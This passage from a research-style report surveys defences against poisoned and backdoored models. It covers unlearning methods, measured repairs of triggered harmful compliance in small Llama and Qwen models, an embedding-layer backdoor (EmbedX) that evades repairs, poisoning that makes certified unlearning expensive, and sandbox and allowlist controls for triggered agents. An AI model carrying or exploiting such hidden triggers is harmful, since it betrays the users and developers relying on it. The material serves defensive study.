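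*Potion* deals with the more realistic case in which the developer has found only part of the poison. Its starting point is selective synaptic dampening, the method that Goel and colleagues found most effective. For each weight $\theta_i$, let $a_i$ be its estimated importance to the poisoned samples already found and $b_i$ its importance to the training data as a whole. The method leaves the weight alone unless $a_i > \alpha b_i$, in which case it sets

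$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i \times \min\left(\frac{\lambda b_i}{a_i},\ 1\right)$$

$\alpha$ determines how many weights the method changes, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly it changes them. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 50 times as important to the poison shrinks to 2% of its original value, while a weight that is five times as important doesn't change.

Damping tolerates missed poison because it doesn't train on the remaining data. If the developer has found 50 of 500 poisoned pictures, the other 450 make up less than 1% of what remains, so they hardly affect the average importance $b_i$. Methods such as SCRUB continue training on the remaining data, including those 450 pictures, and can teach the model the trigger again.

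Damping can damage the model when $b_i$ is estimated badly. If an estimate is ten times too low, a weight with a true ratio of five appears to have a ratio of 50, and the method nearly erases it. Schoepf reduces such errors by basing the estimates on the length of the model's output vector instead of its square, which produces fewer extreme values. Schoepf also helps the developer choose the settings with a program that tries different strengths and measures how far the model's accuracy falls on the poisoned samples already found, counting the attacker's label as correct. The program then allows some extra forgetting to cover the poisoned samples nobody has found.

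Together, the two changes reduced the average loss of ordinary accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These averages cover cases where anywhere from one to all of the poisoned pictures were known. The tests also included a larger image collection and a different type of network, but no language models.

### Repairing language models

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs on small Llama and Qwen models. They first fine-tuned each model to comply with harmful requests that followed a long quotation in the style of Shakespeare. Only 20 of the 440 fine-tuning examples contained this trigger.

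They then tried three repairs that don't require the defender to know the trigger. Realignment fine-tuned the model on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. Safe LoRA works on the small set of additional weights that the attacker trained. It finds the layers where those weights depart most from the difference between a pretrained model and its safety-trained version, and adjusts them to fit that difference. Antidote sets to zero the weights that appear most important for producing harmful answers. The table shows the share of triggered requests that each model failed to refuse, before and after the repair:

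| Model | Realignment | Safe LoRA | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, pretrained | 84% → 86% | 100% → 100% | 94% → 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion, pretrained | 96% → 100% | 74% → 62% | 64% → 98% |
| Llama, 3 billion, assistant | 82% → 88% | 80% → 70% | 84% → 44% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, pretrained | 64% → 72% | 62% → 36% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, assistant | 56% → 6% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 6% |

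Realignment nearly removed the backdoor from only one model, the Qwen assistant. That backdoor may never have been firmly established, because the attack's starting success rate on the assistant was 56% in one test but only 8% and 4% in the others. Each rate comes from 50 requests, so the rise from 82% to 88% is a difference of three answers.

The test also counted any answer without words such as "sorry" or "cannot" as a success for the attack, so a model that wrote nonsense would score 100%. This matters for the pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights, where the attack's success rate on requests *without* the trigger rose from 10% to 100% after realignment and from 4% to 88% after Antidote. Either the repair had removed what little tendency to refuse the model had, or it had damaged the model more generally.

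BEEAR is another repair that works without the trigger. It first searches for a change to the model's internal numbers that brings out the harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change, and repeats both steps. On one set of harmful requests, it reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 0% in the pretrained Qwen model and from 88% to 55% in the larger pretrained Llama model. It barely helped the smallest Llama model. The researchers suspect that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because it uses the model's refusals as examples of good behaviour.

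A defender who knows the trigger can target the backdoor more directly by fine-tuning the model on inputs that contain the trigger, each paired with a normal answer. Ordinary training data lacks such examples. The survey describes a method called SANDE that works this way. If the defender has seen the harmful output but not the trigger, SANDE first learns artificial input vectors that produce the same output, then uses them in place of the trigger. In its developers' tests, SANDE greatly weakened a backdoor modelled on *Sleeper Agents* that ordinary safety training had left in place. But it requires at least part of the harmful output and handles only one trigger at a time.

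A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can also build the repair into that training. Li, Liu and colleagues tested Obliviate, a method that does this without knowing the trigger, on an older language model with backdoors planted before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the model by training small modules called adapters, the attacks' success rate fell from 100% to between 4% and 43%. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights in a different way, the final rate ranged from 10% to 100%.

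An attacker can also put the backdoor where a repair doesn't reach. EmbedX hides it in the embedding layer, the part of a language model that turns each token into numbers. The repair methods Safe LoRA and Antidote change other weights. Safe LoRA eliminated the EmbedX backdoor in one of six tests and left the attack's success rate at or near 100% in three. Antidote made almost no difference on the Llama models. It lowered the success rate by 37 and 55 percentage points in two tests on Qwen, but afterward the model was correct on at most about half of ordinary inputs.

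None of these studies appears to have trained a repaired model further to see whether the backdoor came back. This matters to the company in case B, which may fine-tune the repaired model on its own documents. The studies also tested repairs on backdoors, mostly ones added in fine-tuning, whereas a false account number learned in pretraining has no trigger. Fine-tuning on the supplier's real number is the obvious repair, but these experiments don't show whether the correction would hold when a clerk words the question differently.

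### Making certified unlearning expensive

Certified unlearning would spare the developer this uncertainty, but the proofs cover mainly simple models. In 2022, Marchant and colleagues wrote that certified methods for deep neural networks were still elusive. In 2025, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues cited a notable exception, a method that returns the model to an earlier state and continues training from there. It requires either storing many complete copies of the model or doing a great deal of computation.

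An attacker can also make certified unlearning slow. Marchant and colleagues attacked a method that works on linear models. To delete a set of samples, the method corrects the weights once, using the influence formula given earlier with the sign reversed. The correction isn't perfect, so the developer adds random noise during the original training to hide small errors. After each deletion, the program adds an upper bound on the new error to a running total. Once the total is too large for the noise to hide, the proof no longer holds and the program retrains the model from scratch.

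The attacker contributes samples designed to add as much as possible to that total, and later asks the developer to delete them. In one test, a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s handled an average of 132 deletions between retrainings with ordinary samples, but only about eight with the attacker's. A correction takes roughly a thousandth of the time of retraining, so the average time per deletion rose from about 0.9% of the time of a full retraining to 11%. Across all the tests, the number of deletions between retrainings fell by 67–100%, where 100% means that every poisoned deletion triggered a retraining.

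The samples didn't noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, so the developer had no warning before the deletion requests arrived. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had similar data instead of the developer's own. A developer can defend against it by adding more noise or limiting the size of the weights more strictly, but stronger protection tends to make the model less accurate. Methods that always take the same time can't be slowed down this way, though their repairs might be less complete.

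### Keeping a poisoned model in service

A developer that can't yet replace or repair its model can limit what the poison does. If it knows the trigger, it can delete the trigger from every input, including retrieved pages and files. This is easy for a rare string that ordinary text hardly ever contains, but impractical for the file paths used by Hu and colleagues, because the agent needs those paths to do its work. Blocking one trigger also may not be enough. In EmbedX, three different rare words set off the same backdoor, and each worked every time.

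Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control the agent's actions, since the attacker's command has to run whatever the trigger was. They suggest several controls:

- run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage;
- give it only the permissions its task requires;
- allow only listed operations, or ask a person to confirm risky ones;
- have a separate classifier check each command before it runs.

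Some controls depend more than others on recognising the attack. Suppose an agent like the largest one tested meets a triggering path 100 times a month and issues the malicious command 51 times. A classifier that catches 95% of the commands would still let two or three through, and one may be enough for the attacker. A rule that allows downloads only from approved addresses would stop all 51 without having to recognise them as malicious, unless the attacker put the script on an approved site. Human confirmation depends on people reading what they approve, which is harder to sustain when most requests are routine.

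In case B, the finance software could compare any account number in the assistant's answer with the supplier's verified record and block the payment if they differ. The check works whether or not the developer finds the forged invoices.

These controls are all outside the model, so its weights stay poisoned. If another team runs a copy of the model without the controls, the backdoor will still work or the model will still give the false account number.
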